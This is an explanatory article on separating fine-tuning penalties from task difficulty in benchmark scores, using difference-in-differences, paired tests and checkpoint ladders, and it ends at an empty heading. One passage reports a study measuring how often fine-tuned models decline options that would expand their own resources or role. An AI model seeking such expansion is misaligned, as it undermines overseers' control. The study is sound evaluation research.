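# Telling Fine-Tuning Penalties from Task Difficulty in Benchmark Results

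## Why a low score after fine-tuning has several possible causes

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains the same network further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or do particular kinds of work well. Developers and outside researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A low score after post-training can have several causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. People often blame the post-training, which may have made the model worse at the task, a loss called the "alignment tax". But the task may also be one that no version of the model does well, or the test may use a format that suits one version worse than another.

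### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since both occur in its training data. Developers usually begin turning it into an assistant with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which they collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, this is the step that turns a base model into an "instruct" model.

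The classic next step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Much later work followed the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and named the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the SFT step. Contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to fit a *reward model*, a network that scores a response to a prompt, with higher scores for responses the contractors would probably prefer. The team then trained the model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO shifts the weights toward answers that score higher.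 A penalty term limits how far the model drifts from the SFT model.

A *tuned model* is any copy of the model after some or all of this training. Released versions are often labeled "instruct" or "chat", but papers use such labels loosely, which can mislead readers. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "base" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already post-trained, because the experiments start there. A loss measured from that starting point includes only the effect of the added training and leaves out any loss from Meta's own post-training.

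### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a set of *items*, each a question or task with a reference answer or another way to mark the response. The benchmark's *score* is usually the average mark over all items. The *interface* is everything between the model's weights and that score except the task itself: the wording and layout of the prompt, the chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's), the token sampling method, the rule that extracts an answer from the output, and the grader.

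Answer format can greatly affect a model's score. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks mark answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Suppose an item asks by how many points a team won, and the reference answer is "7". The outputs "7" and "They won by 7 points" are both correct, but the first scores 100 and the second scores 33, because only one of its five words matches (precision 1/5, recall 1, so F1 = 1/3). Fine-tuning on conversational responses would plausibly make a model more likely to produce the longer answer.

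Base models can also fail to answer questions that they answer on other attempts. In one sample that Ouyang and colleagues printed, GPT-3 received a short program and a question about the purpose of a list in it, and it output four multiple-choice options with no answer. They chose that prompt to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time. A grader that checked only one sample could therefore record either a pass or a fail for the same model.

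### One low score, three causes

The largest InstructGPT model trained with plain PPO scores 13.1 out of 100 on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Three explanations fit this score equally well. Fine-tuning may have damaged an ability that GPT-3 had, DROP may be hard for every version of GPT-3, or the prompt and F1 scoring may suit this version badly.

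The scores that Ouyang and colleagues list for the other versions suggest that all three causes contribute. GPT-3 reaches only 27.5 with the same prompt. So of the 87 points that the PPO model misses, about 72 were already missing before fine-tuning, and the other 14 or so were lost during post-training. These scores are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no solved examples. With a few solved examples (few-shot), the PPO model rises to 27.8 and GPT-3 to 35.3, which cuts the gap between them roughly in half.

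The gap between settings is larger for the SFT model, which scores 15.8 zero-shot, almost 12 points below GPT-3, and 35.9 few-shot, slightly above GPT-3. The zero-shot score alone would suggest that SFT had badly damaged the model's reading comprehension, while the few-shot score would suggest no harm. Solved examples show the model what a short answer looks like, so part of the zero-shot loss may come from answer style. The examples may also help with the reasoning itself, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

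### Where the question came from

The term *alignment tax* predates the measurements of it. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. On LessWrong's page about it, the term covers extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Benchmark papers mostly use it only for lost performance, but they define that loss differently. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) equates the tax with forgetting, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term only for lost abilities that a better prompt can restore.

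Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early measurement without RLHF in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before the test questions and compared scores with and without them. On two Python coding tests, this prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. The formatting of the Lambada items affected scores much more than the prompt did.

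InstructGPT attached the term to RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO training lowered scores on DROP, on SQuAD (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable), on HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending to a short text) and on French-to-English translation. They worried about the incentive: if aligned models are weaker, people have a reason to use unaligned ones. Their remedy was to mix updates on ordinary pretraining text into the PPO training, a variant they called PPO-ptx. It maximizes

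$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, the β term penalizes drift from the SFT model, and the γ term rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Plain PPO sets γ to zero. The 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows.

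| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
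| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining mix raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level and brought few-shot SQuAD back to it. It recovered most of the loss in translation but almost none of the zero-shot loss on DROP. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not remove the regressions in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with β at 100 times its default. Not every benchmark score fell after fine-tuning. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model's zero-shot accuracy rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% after plain PPO.

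The difference between the SFT and PPO columns is not quite a safe measure of the effect of PPO training. The SFT models that Ouyang and colleagues describe were trained on the demonstrations for sixteen epochs, while the models from which PPO started were trained on them for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Some of the difference may therefore come from the different SFT runs.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At Anthropic, they applied RLHF to models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and compared each with its untuned counterpart on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. Small models lost accuracy, severely in some cases. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot ones,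 and the team called these gains "alignment bonuses". Coding results followed the same pattern across model sizes. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team tried ten combinations of sampling settings and used the best one for each version, and the RLHF version still scored higher. But prompting the base code model gave slightly better results again, so a good prompt may also provide that bonus.

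It is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to model size. Bai and colleagues had collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled the large models' output more closely than the small models'. They also listed the options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which they say raises large models' scores and lowers small models'. They caution that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, so a rigid test may offer only answers that the tuned model would rarely give. When they tried to measure gender bias with sentence openings such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to continue with a gendered word, and the results were mostly noise.

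### Why models from different developers do not settle it

On HellaSwag, which both teams used, OpenAI's plain PPO model lost about four points zero-shot, while Anthropic's 52-billion model gained. Comparing the two models can't show what caused OpenAI's loss, because they differ in too many ways. InstructGPT went through SFT before reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's models instead went through a light step that trained the effect of a prompt into the weights. Anthropic trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and used larger reward models than OpenAI, whose reward models had at most 6 billion parameters. The base models also differed in size and pretraining data. Each of these differences could change a HellaSwag score.

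Comparing more models gives a better picture of how abilities go together, but a low score after fine-tuning can still have several causes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed scores from a varied population of models and found three underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) that relate differently to model size and to instruction tuning. This is a reason to expect fine-tuning to help some scores and hurt others. But the evidence is a correlation across models, and a developer that tunes its models more heavily may also train them on better text, so differences in scores may not come from the tuning.

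Training recipes have also grown longer since 2022. After SFT, many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs tests on code. The openly documented *Olmo 3* (2025) combines SFT, preference tuning and verifiable rewards. Much of this training aims directly at higher scores in mathematics and coding, so a tuned model today often beats its base model on the benchmarks where people once looked for a fine-tuning penalty.

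Losses still occur, and they depend on the details of a single step. In *R-Align* (2026), two RLHF runs on Qwen3-8B used differently trained reward models, and the resulting models scored 58.3 and 64.2 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) says it is "widely observed" that alignment impairs reasoning and accuracy, a claim too general to test.

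A testable version of the question is whether a specific training step lowered a specific score. SFT lowered the DROP score when the prompt contained no examples, but not when it contained a few. It is therefore also necessary to ask whether the step lowers the score only under certain conditions.

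## The basic comparison: two checkpoints and two tasks

Researchers can find out whether a training step lowered a score by comparing two *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights saved before and after that step. They also need two tasks to find out whether the step does harm only under certain conditions. The *target task* has the feature they suspect causes the harm, and the *control task* is similar but lacks it. For example, if they suspect that fine-tuning hurts arithmetic with large numbers, the control task could be the same word problems with small numbers. Testing both checkpoints on both tasks gives four scores.

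### The four scores and what to subtract

Suppose a base model and a tuned model get these percentages right. The numbers are invented.

| | Control task | Target task | Gap between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Tuned model | 78 | 45 | 33 |
| Effect of tuning (tuned minus base) | −2 | −15 | |

The effect of tuning on a task is the tuned model's score minus the base model's score. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects:

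$$I=\underbrace{(\text{tuned}_{\text{target}}-\text{base}_{\text{target}})}_{\text{effect on target}}-\underbrace{(\text{tuned}_{\text{control}}-\text{base}_{\text{control}})}_{\text{effect on control}}$$

Here the difference between the two changes is −15 − (−2) = −13 points. Economists and statisticians call this quantity a *difference-in-differences*. Equivalently, the gap between the tasks grew by 13 points, from 20 to 33. So 20 points of the tuned model's gap were already present in the base model, and the other 13 appeared only after tuning.

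The base model's scores account for how hard the target task is. Without them, a reader might blame fine-tuning for the whole 33-point gap between the tuned model's 78 on the control task and its 45 on the target task. The control task shows whether the damage is general. The target score's fall from 60 to 45 can't show this on its own, because every other score might also have fallen by 15 points.

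The same arithmetic works for any earlier and later checkpoint, such as an SFT model before and after reinforcement learning.

A tuned model's scores can put two tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with a version tuned for longevity research. The base model scored 38.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 70.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, so GSM8K was much easier for it. The tuned model's scores were in the opposite order, at 22.0% on MMLU-Pro and 6.6% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 63 points on GSM8K and 16 on MMLU-Pro, while raising it from 21.7% to 63.1% on the study's main benchmark. These scores can't show that mathematics was the reason for the larger drop on GSM8K, because the two benchmarks also differ in answer format and length of working.

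In other cases, the base checkpoint also scores low. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether models reproduce the direction of 141 differences between groups of people. Two halves of the human data agreed on 95% of them, and the post-trained models fell far short of that. The base checkpoints of the same seven model families reproduced only 53.5% to 69.9%, so post-training did not create the shortfall.

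### How the patterns differ

Keeping the base model's scores at 80 and 60 and varying the tuned model's scores shows what each cause looks like.

| Pattern | Tuned: control | Tuned: target | Effect on control | Effect on target | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General damage | 65 | 45 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Condition-specific damage | 80 | 45 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
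| A little general damage, more specific damage | 78 | 45 | −2 | −15 | −13 |
| Uneven improvement | 90 | 60 | +10 | 0 | −10 |

The tuned model scores 45 on the target in three of these rows, for three different reasons, so that score alone isn't enough to identify the effect of tuning. The interaction alone isn't enough either. It is zero both when tuning does nothing and when tuning lowers every score by 15 points. It is negative in the last row, where no score fell, because the control task improved more than the target. Current post-training could plausibly produce that last pattern. A study should therefore report all four scores along with the interaction.

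The two columns can also be two test conditions applied to the same questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, then used unrelated questions to measure how often it declined options that would expand its own resources or role. The earlier checkpoint in his comparison was itself fine-tuned, on correct advice only, so the difference reflects harmful advice rather than fine-tuning in general. When 75% of the advice was subtly harmful, the rate of declining fell by 1.2 points with step-by-step reasoning on and by 30.4 points with it off. The interaction is about 29 points, and detecting it requires testing in both modes.

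### What the subtraction assumes

The interaction measures condition-specific damage only if the two checkpoints differ solely in the step under study. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) faced a similar problem with a change to a translation prompt rather than to the weights. It tested how much a model gains when the prompt supplies entries from a knowledge base. The enriched prompt also contained worked examples, so the paper compared it with a prompt that had the same examples but no entries. A comparison with a bare prompt would also have counted any benefit from the examples. For Qwen3-4B, the entries raised the score for names and terms by 70 points on items that overlapped with the knowledge base and lowered it by 3 points on independent items.

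The interface must also affect both tasks alike. In the InstructGPT results, with DROP as the target and HellaSwag as the control, the interaction between GPT-3 and the plain PPO model is −10.6 points zero-shot (−14.4 on DROP against −3.8 on HellaSwag) but only −4.3 few-shot. The weights are the same in both comparisons, so more than half of the apparent DROP-specific damage in the zero-shot result depends on the prompt. HellaSwag is a poor control here because it is multiple choice, so wordy answers can't lower the score as they can on DROP.

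Finally, the control task should differ from the other task only in lacking the suspected feature. If the word problems with large numbers are also longer, tuning may have hurt the model's ability to read long problems, and the interaction would look the same. Researchers can check for this by adding a second control task with long problems and small numbers.

Economists face the same difficulty when, for example, one region raises its minimum wage and a neighboring region does not. They can subtract the change in employment in the second region from the change in the first, assuming that employment would have changed equally in both without the rise. For language models, this *parallel-trends* assumption means that, without the suspected feature, tuning would have changed the target score by as many points as it changed the control score. Whether equal point losses are really equivalent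 depends on the scoring scale, particularly when one task starts near the top or bottom of it.

*A novel method for controlling unobserved confounding using double confounders* states the assumption in terms of hidden causes. Those that differ between the groups must stay constant over time, and those that change over time must be the same for both groups. Benchmarks can easily break the first part. A question's length doesn't change when a developer tunes a model, but its effect on the score may change. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, included simulations of fixed traits whose effect on the outcome changes. Economists often check for parallel trends in the years before a policy began. A rough equivalent here is to test several control tasks that all lack the feature. If tuning changes their scores by very different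 amounts, there is little reason to trust any one of them as a guide to the target.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists have a related tool, the *negative control*. When studying whether a drug causes a disease, they may also look at an outcome that the drug could not plausibly affect. If patients on the drug have more of that outcome too, something other than the drug must explain it. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the drug must not cause this second outcome, and the outcome must be open to the same biases as the disease, including biases in measurement. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* adds that the same hidden factors must influence the detection of both outcomes. For a benchmark, both tasks must therefore use the same kind of prompt, answer extraction and grader.

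A control task fits this scheme only partly. It can share the target's biases, but tuning may also change the model's real ability on it, since general damage lowers the control score too. A drop on the control task can therefore mean that the model got worse at everything or that the prompt suits the tuned model badly. The four scores can't distinguish these explanations, but the subtraction removes either effect from the interaction if it is equal on both tasks. The term is more exact when researchers have good reason to expect that tuning won't affect the control. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, use it for the steadily growing number series that they compare with explosively growing ones in a forecasting experiment on Llama-3.1.

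A flat control score can also be misleading. *Negative controls* warns that opposing biases can cancel out and leave a result near zero. For example, fine-tuning could weaken a model's knowledge but make its answers easier for the grader to read, leaving the control score unchanged.

### Testing the same items

Each task has a limited number of items, so all four scores contain noise. Much of it disappears if both checkpoints answer the same items, because some items are easy for both and others are hard for both. The comparison can then use the difference on each item instead of two separate averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis and gives its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

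$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_{\text{tuned}})+\text{Var}(s_{\text{base}})-2\,\text{Cov}(s_{\text{tuned}},s_{\text{base}})}{n}}$$

Here *s* is a checkpoint's score on an item and *n* is the number of items. The more the two checkpoints agree on which items are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error.

Suppose each task in the invented example has 200 items. On the target task, the base model gets 120 right and the tuned model gets 90. The base model alone is right on 40 items, and the tuned model alone is right on 10. *McNemar's test* uses only these 50 disagreements. If tuning made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would come up less than once in 10,000 tries. On the control task, where the tuned model loses 14 items and gains 10, a split at least that uneven would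 come up about half the time. Pairing the results by item also lowers the standard error of the target effect from 4.9 points to 3.4.

When answers are not scored simply as right or wrong, researchers can use the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. It ranks the per-item differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses, so a few enormous differences can't dominate the result. Merrill and colleagues chose it because some of their forecast errors were many orders of magnitude larger than others. However, the test doesn't estimate the size of the average loss.

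A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for almost any quantity, including the interaction. The researcher draws items at random with replacement, keeping both checkpoints' marks for each item together, and recalculates the interaction. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only two tasks and simple marks, the researcher can instead calculate the interaction's standard error by squaring the standard errors of the two effects, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the example, standard errors of 3.4 and 2.4 points give 4.2 for the interaction, so the 95% interval around −13 runs from about −21 to −5.

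A common mistake is to test each task separately instead of testing the interaction, which is the difference between the two changes in score. Suppose tuning lowers the target score by 6 points and the control score by 4, each with a margin of error of 5. The interaction is only −2 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so these results don't show that the damage is specific to the target, even though only the target's drop is statistically significant.

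Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. DROP has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss all of them. Miller calculated the standard error for a set of 9,622 DROP questions on 588 passages and got 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent, but 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports both paired and grouped comparisons, although its paper attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item rather than to shared passages. A bootstrap can account for related questions by drawing whole groups. Kaplan, for example, asked each question in six wordings and resampled questions rather than individual wordings.

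Sampling only one answer per item adds noise. When Kaplan put the same 180 questions to unchanged models twice, the two results typically differed by about 3 points, more than the 2-point control effect in the example. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two answers per item cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. In that case, no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Repeated answers to one item form a group, and counting them as separate items would make the result look too precise.

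### When a score seems unchanged

Researchers often need to show that tuning did *not* affect the control task. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, because data compatible with zero change may be just as compatible with a large loss. Kaplan, for instance, gave models 35 harmful requests. The unmodified Qwen model refused 87.1% of them, and the version fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 78.6%. He treats this drop of 8.5 points as within the noise, but with so few requests he could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so fine-tuning may well have had an effect. In the persona study, post-training changed the score significantly in only one of the seven families, and the researchers rightly call the other six changes "unresolved".

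The smallest effect that a test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, and it is useful to calculate this before running the test. For the 200-item control task it is almost 7 points, and halving it would take four times as many items.

To claim that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers need to show that its whole confidence interval lies within an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance in *CheckerBench*. In their benchmark, AI agents write programs that find security flaws in code. To test whether models do better when they recognize a published flaw, they ran 100 tasks with the original names in the code and again with those names changed. Success fell by 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the names were changed. Under their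 rule, they can claim that the effect is small only if the 95% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

Both drops look small, but 100 tasks are too few for the 3-point drop to meet this rule. Even if only three tasks had changed from success to failure and the other 97 had stayed the same, the upper end of the interval would be above 5. The result is a reason to suspect that recognition matters little, but establishing that would require a larger sample.

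Kaplan instead reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own margin. He uses 90% because the method tests each side separately at the usual 5% level. He also gives 5 points as a reference margin, but he did not fix it before measuring, which leaves more room to choose one that suits the results. For the model trained on 75% harmful advice and tested with reasoning on, even the 95% interval (−3.2 to +1.4) lies well within 5 points of zero. This is good evidence that the effect is negligible in that mode, but the claim does not extend to testing with reasoning off, where there was a 30-point drop.

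With 200 items, the 95% interval for the invented control effect of −2 runs from about −7 to +3. The data support the claim that tuning hurt the target more than the control, but the interval extends past the 5-point margin, so they don't support the claim that tuning left the control unharmed. With 1,000 items and the same rates of disagreement, the interval would run from about −4 to 0, and the data would support both claims.

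## Matching the checkpoints and separating the training steps

The four-score comparison requires two checkpoints that differ in only one training step, and these are often hard to get. Developers usually release only the base model and the finished instruct model, with a lot of training between them. To attribute a penalty to a single step, researchers need intermediate checkpoints or have to do some of the training themselves.

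### What lies between base and instruct

To turn a base model into an instruct model, a developer trains it to expect a chat template and may also run SFT, preference training, safety training and reinforcement learning on maths and code. Each of these can lower a benchmark score. SFT may make answers wordier, safety training may make the model refuse questions it could answer, and training on a template may make it worse at prompts without one. The difference between the base and instruct scores is the combined effect of all this training, so it can't show that RLHF caused a drop. A gain from one step can also hide a loss from another. If SFT lowers the score by 8 points and reinforcement learning raises it by 8, the base and instruct scores are equal. The Llama-3.1 forecasting experiment by Merrill and colleagues has the same limit because it compares base with instruct models.

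In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers into clusters. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of the questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model. Liu calls this homogenisation an alignment tax because some methods estimate a model's uncertainty from the disagreement among its answers, and there is no disagreement to measure when all ten are equivalent.

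Liu concludes that alignment caused the change. That is reasonable if "alignment" means everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining, but it doesn't identify which step was responsible. The developers have not published an SFT-only checkpoint for this model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27.5-point difference came from SFT and how much came from later training.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

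The base checkpoint can also be a poor starting point. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several models whose developers prepared them for benchmark-style tasks during pretraining. The pretraining data for Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of the pretraining text to resemble tasks such as question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose the mixture of pretraining text partly by checking its effect on benchmark scores. None of these models had gone through a separate fine-tuning phase, so they all counted as base models.

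Pretraining now often ends with a separate phase on selected data, called *midtraining*, which gives developers another place to add instructions. The base model of Olmo 3 went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens after 6 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Any gain or loss from this early treatment is already part of the base model's score. If instruction data in pretraining lowered the score by 5 points and SFT lowered it by another 3, comparing the base and SFT checkpoints would show only the 3-point loss.

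### A checkpoint after every step

When a developer saves and releases a checkpoint after each step, researchers can test the whole ladder and see where the score changes. Liu did this for two model families, paying particular attention to DPO. From its pairs of preferred and rejected answers, DPO trains the model to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

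Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO (usually the SFT model), *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* is the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. A smaller β lets the model move further from that copy. Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't need the model to generate new answers during training.

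The two ladders are Zephyr, built on Mistral-7B, and Tulu-3, built on Llama-3.1-8B. Zephyr's DPO step used about 60,000 preference pairs. Liu again sampled ten answers to each of the 200 questions.

| Ladder | Checkpoint | Questions with a single cluster | Mean clusters per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT + DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu-3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
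| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | SFT + DPO + verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Zephyr results are too weak to support the claim in Liu's abstract that they locate the cause in "DPO, not SFT". With 200 questions, 1.5% is three questions and 4.0% is eight. Even if all three were among the eight, only five questions would have changed, and a split of 5 to 0 comes up by chance about 6% of the time. Liu's much smaller p-values come from the number of clusters per question, which fell by about 0.6 at each step, so by that measure SFT and DPO contributed about equally.

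Which training step looks worse depends on the measurement. Liu also measured *token entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In the Zephyr ladder, it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and then to 0.776 after DPO, so the drop at DPO was more than twice as large.

In the Tulu-3 ladder, the last step raised the number of clusters, and the final model did not differ significantly from its base. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's statement that DPO drives the collapse in both families. The last step combines DPO with reinforcement learning, so one could have reduced variety while the other restored it.

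Neither ladder comes close to the 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, so they are weak evidence of where that larger effect arose. Some of that effect depends on answer length. Liu grouped answers into a cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, and capped answers at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens cut the instruct model's single-cluster rate from 32% to 8%, while the base model's rate stayed near zero.

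Karouzos and colleagues tracked the same kind of loss across the training of Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints for several lines of post-training. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each step as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

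| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Testing only the Think models would suggest that SFT causes nearly all of the loss, while testing only the Instruct models would suggest that DPO matters too. Knowing whether a step is SFT or DPO is therefore not enough to predict its effect. Karouzos and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference is that Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

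The Instruct row is also easy to misread, because its SFT run started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity left at that point, and the Instruct SFT run raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table is therefore the combined result of two SFT runs, the second of which increased diversity. To find the effect of a step, researchers have to compare a checkpoint with the one it was trained from.

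Lower diversity is not always a loss of ability, since some of the missing answers were wrong. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions.

When every checkpoint is available, a ladder avoids blaming one step for a change that happened at another. But it measures each step only in its place in the sequence. DPO removed little diversity from the Think models, perhaps because SFT had left little to remove, and its effect might have been very different if the steps had come in another order. The ladder also doesn't separate the effects of the data, algorithm and settings within each step.

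### Varying the amount of training

Researchers can study the effect of a single training step by testing the model at many points during it. If the step causes the damage, the damage should usually grow as the step continues. Lin and colleagues used this design in 2023 with OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned the base model on conversations and measured all later changes against that fine-tuned model, so their estimate of the alignment tax excluded the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

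Their main RLHF method was *rejection sampling*. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer. They then repeat the cycle with the updated model. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so a researcher with only two checkpoints could have found a gain, a loss or no change, depending on when the second one was saved.

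A steady decline within one run can't come from differences between base models or SFT data, because these stay fixed. It is also harder to explain by an abrupt change in the interface, such as a new chat template. But a gradual change in style could still produce it. If answers grow slightly longer with each cycle, the F1 score for reading comprehension will fall slightly each time. The reward, the number of updates and the distance from the original weights also increase together, so the curve doesn't show whether training on human preferences caused the decline or whether any training of that length would have.

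Lin and colleagues also varied the dose without further training, by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With α at 0, the averaged model is the model before RLHF, and with α at 1 it is the model after. Values in between recovered benchmark performance but lost some of the reward. This trade-off was better than with nearly every other method they tried, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and training only a small set of added weights. They also tried mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix had up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

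Averaging the RLHF model's weights with the pre-RLHF weights in only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Some of the original loss therefore wasn't necessary for the higher reward. But the recovery doesn't show that the RLHF model still had the lost ability, because averaging partly restores the weights from before RLHF, when the model had it.

These results come from small models and older recipes, although the team confirmed the main findings on Mistral-7B. More recent work applies the dose design to a different problem, the leaking of test questions into training data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) varied the number of copies of a mathematics test set in a model's training data and found that the effect depended on that number.

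### A comparison model trained on something else

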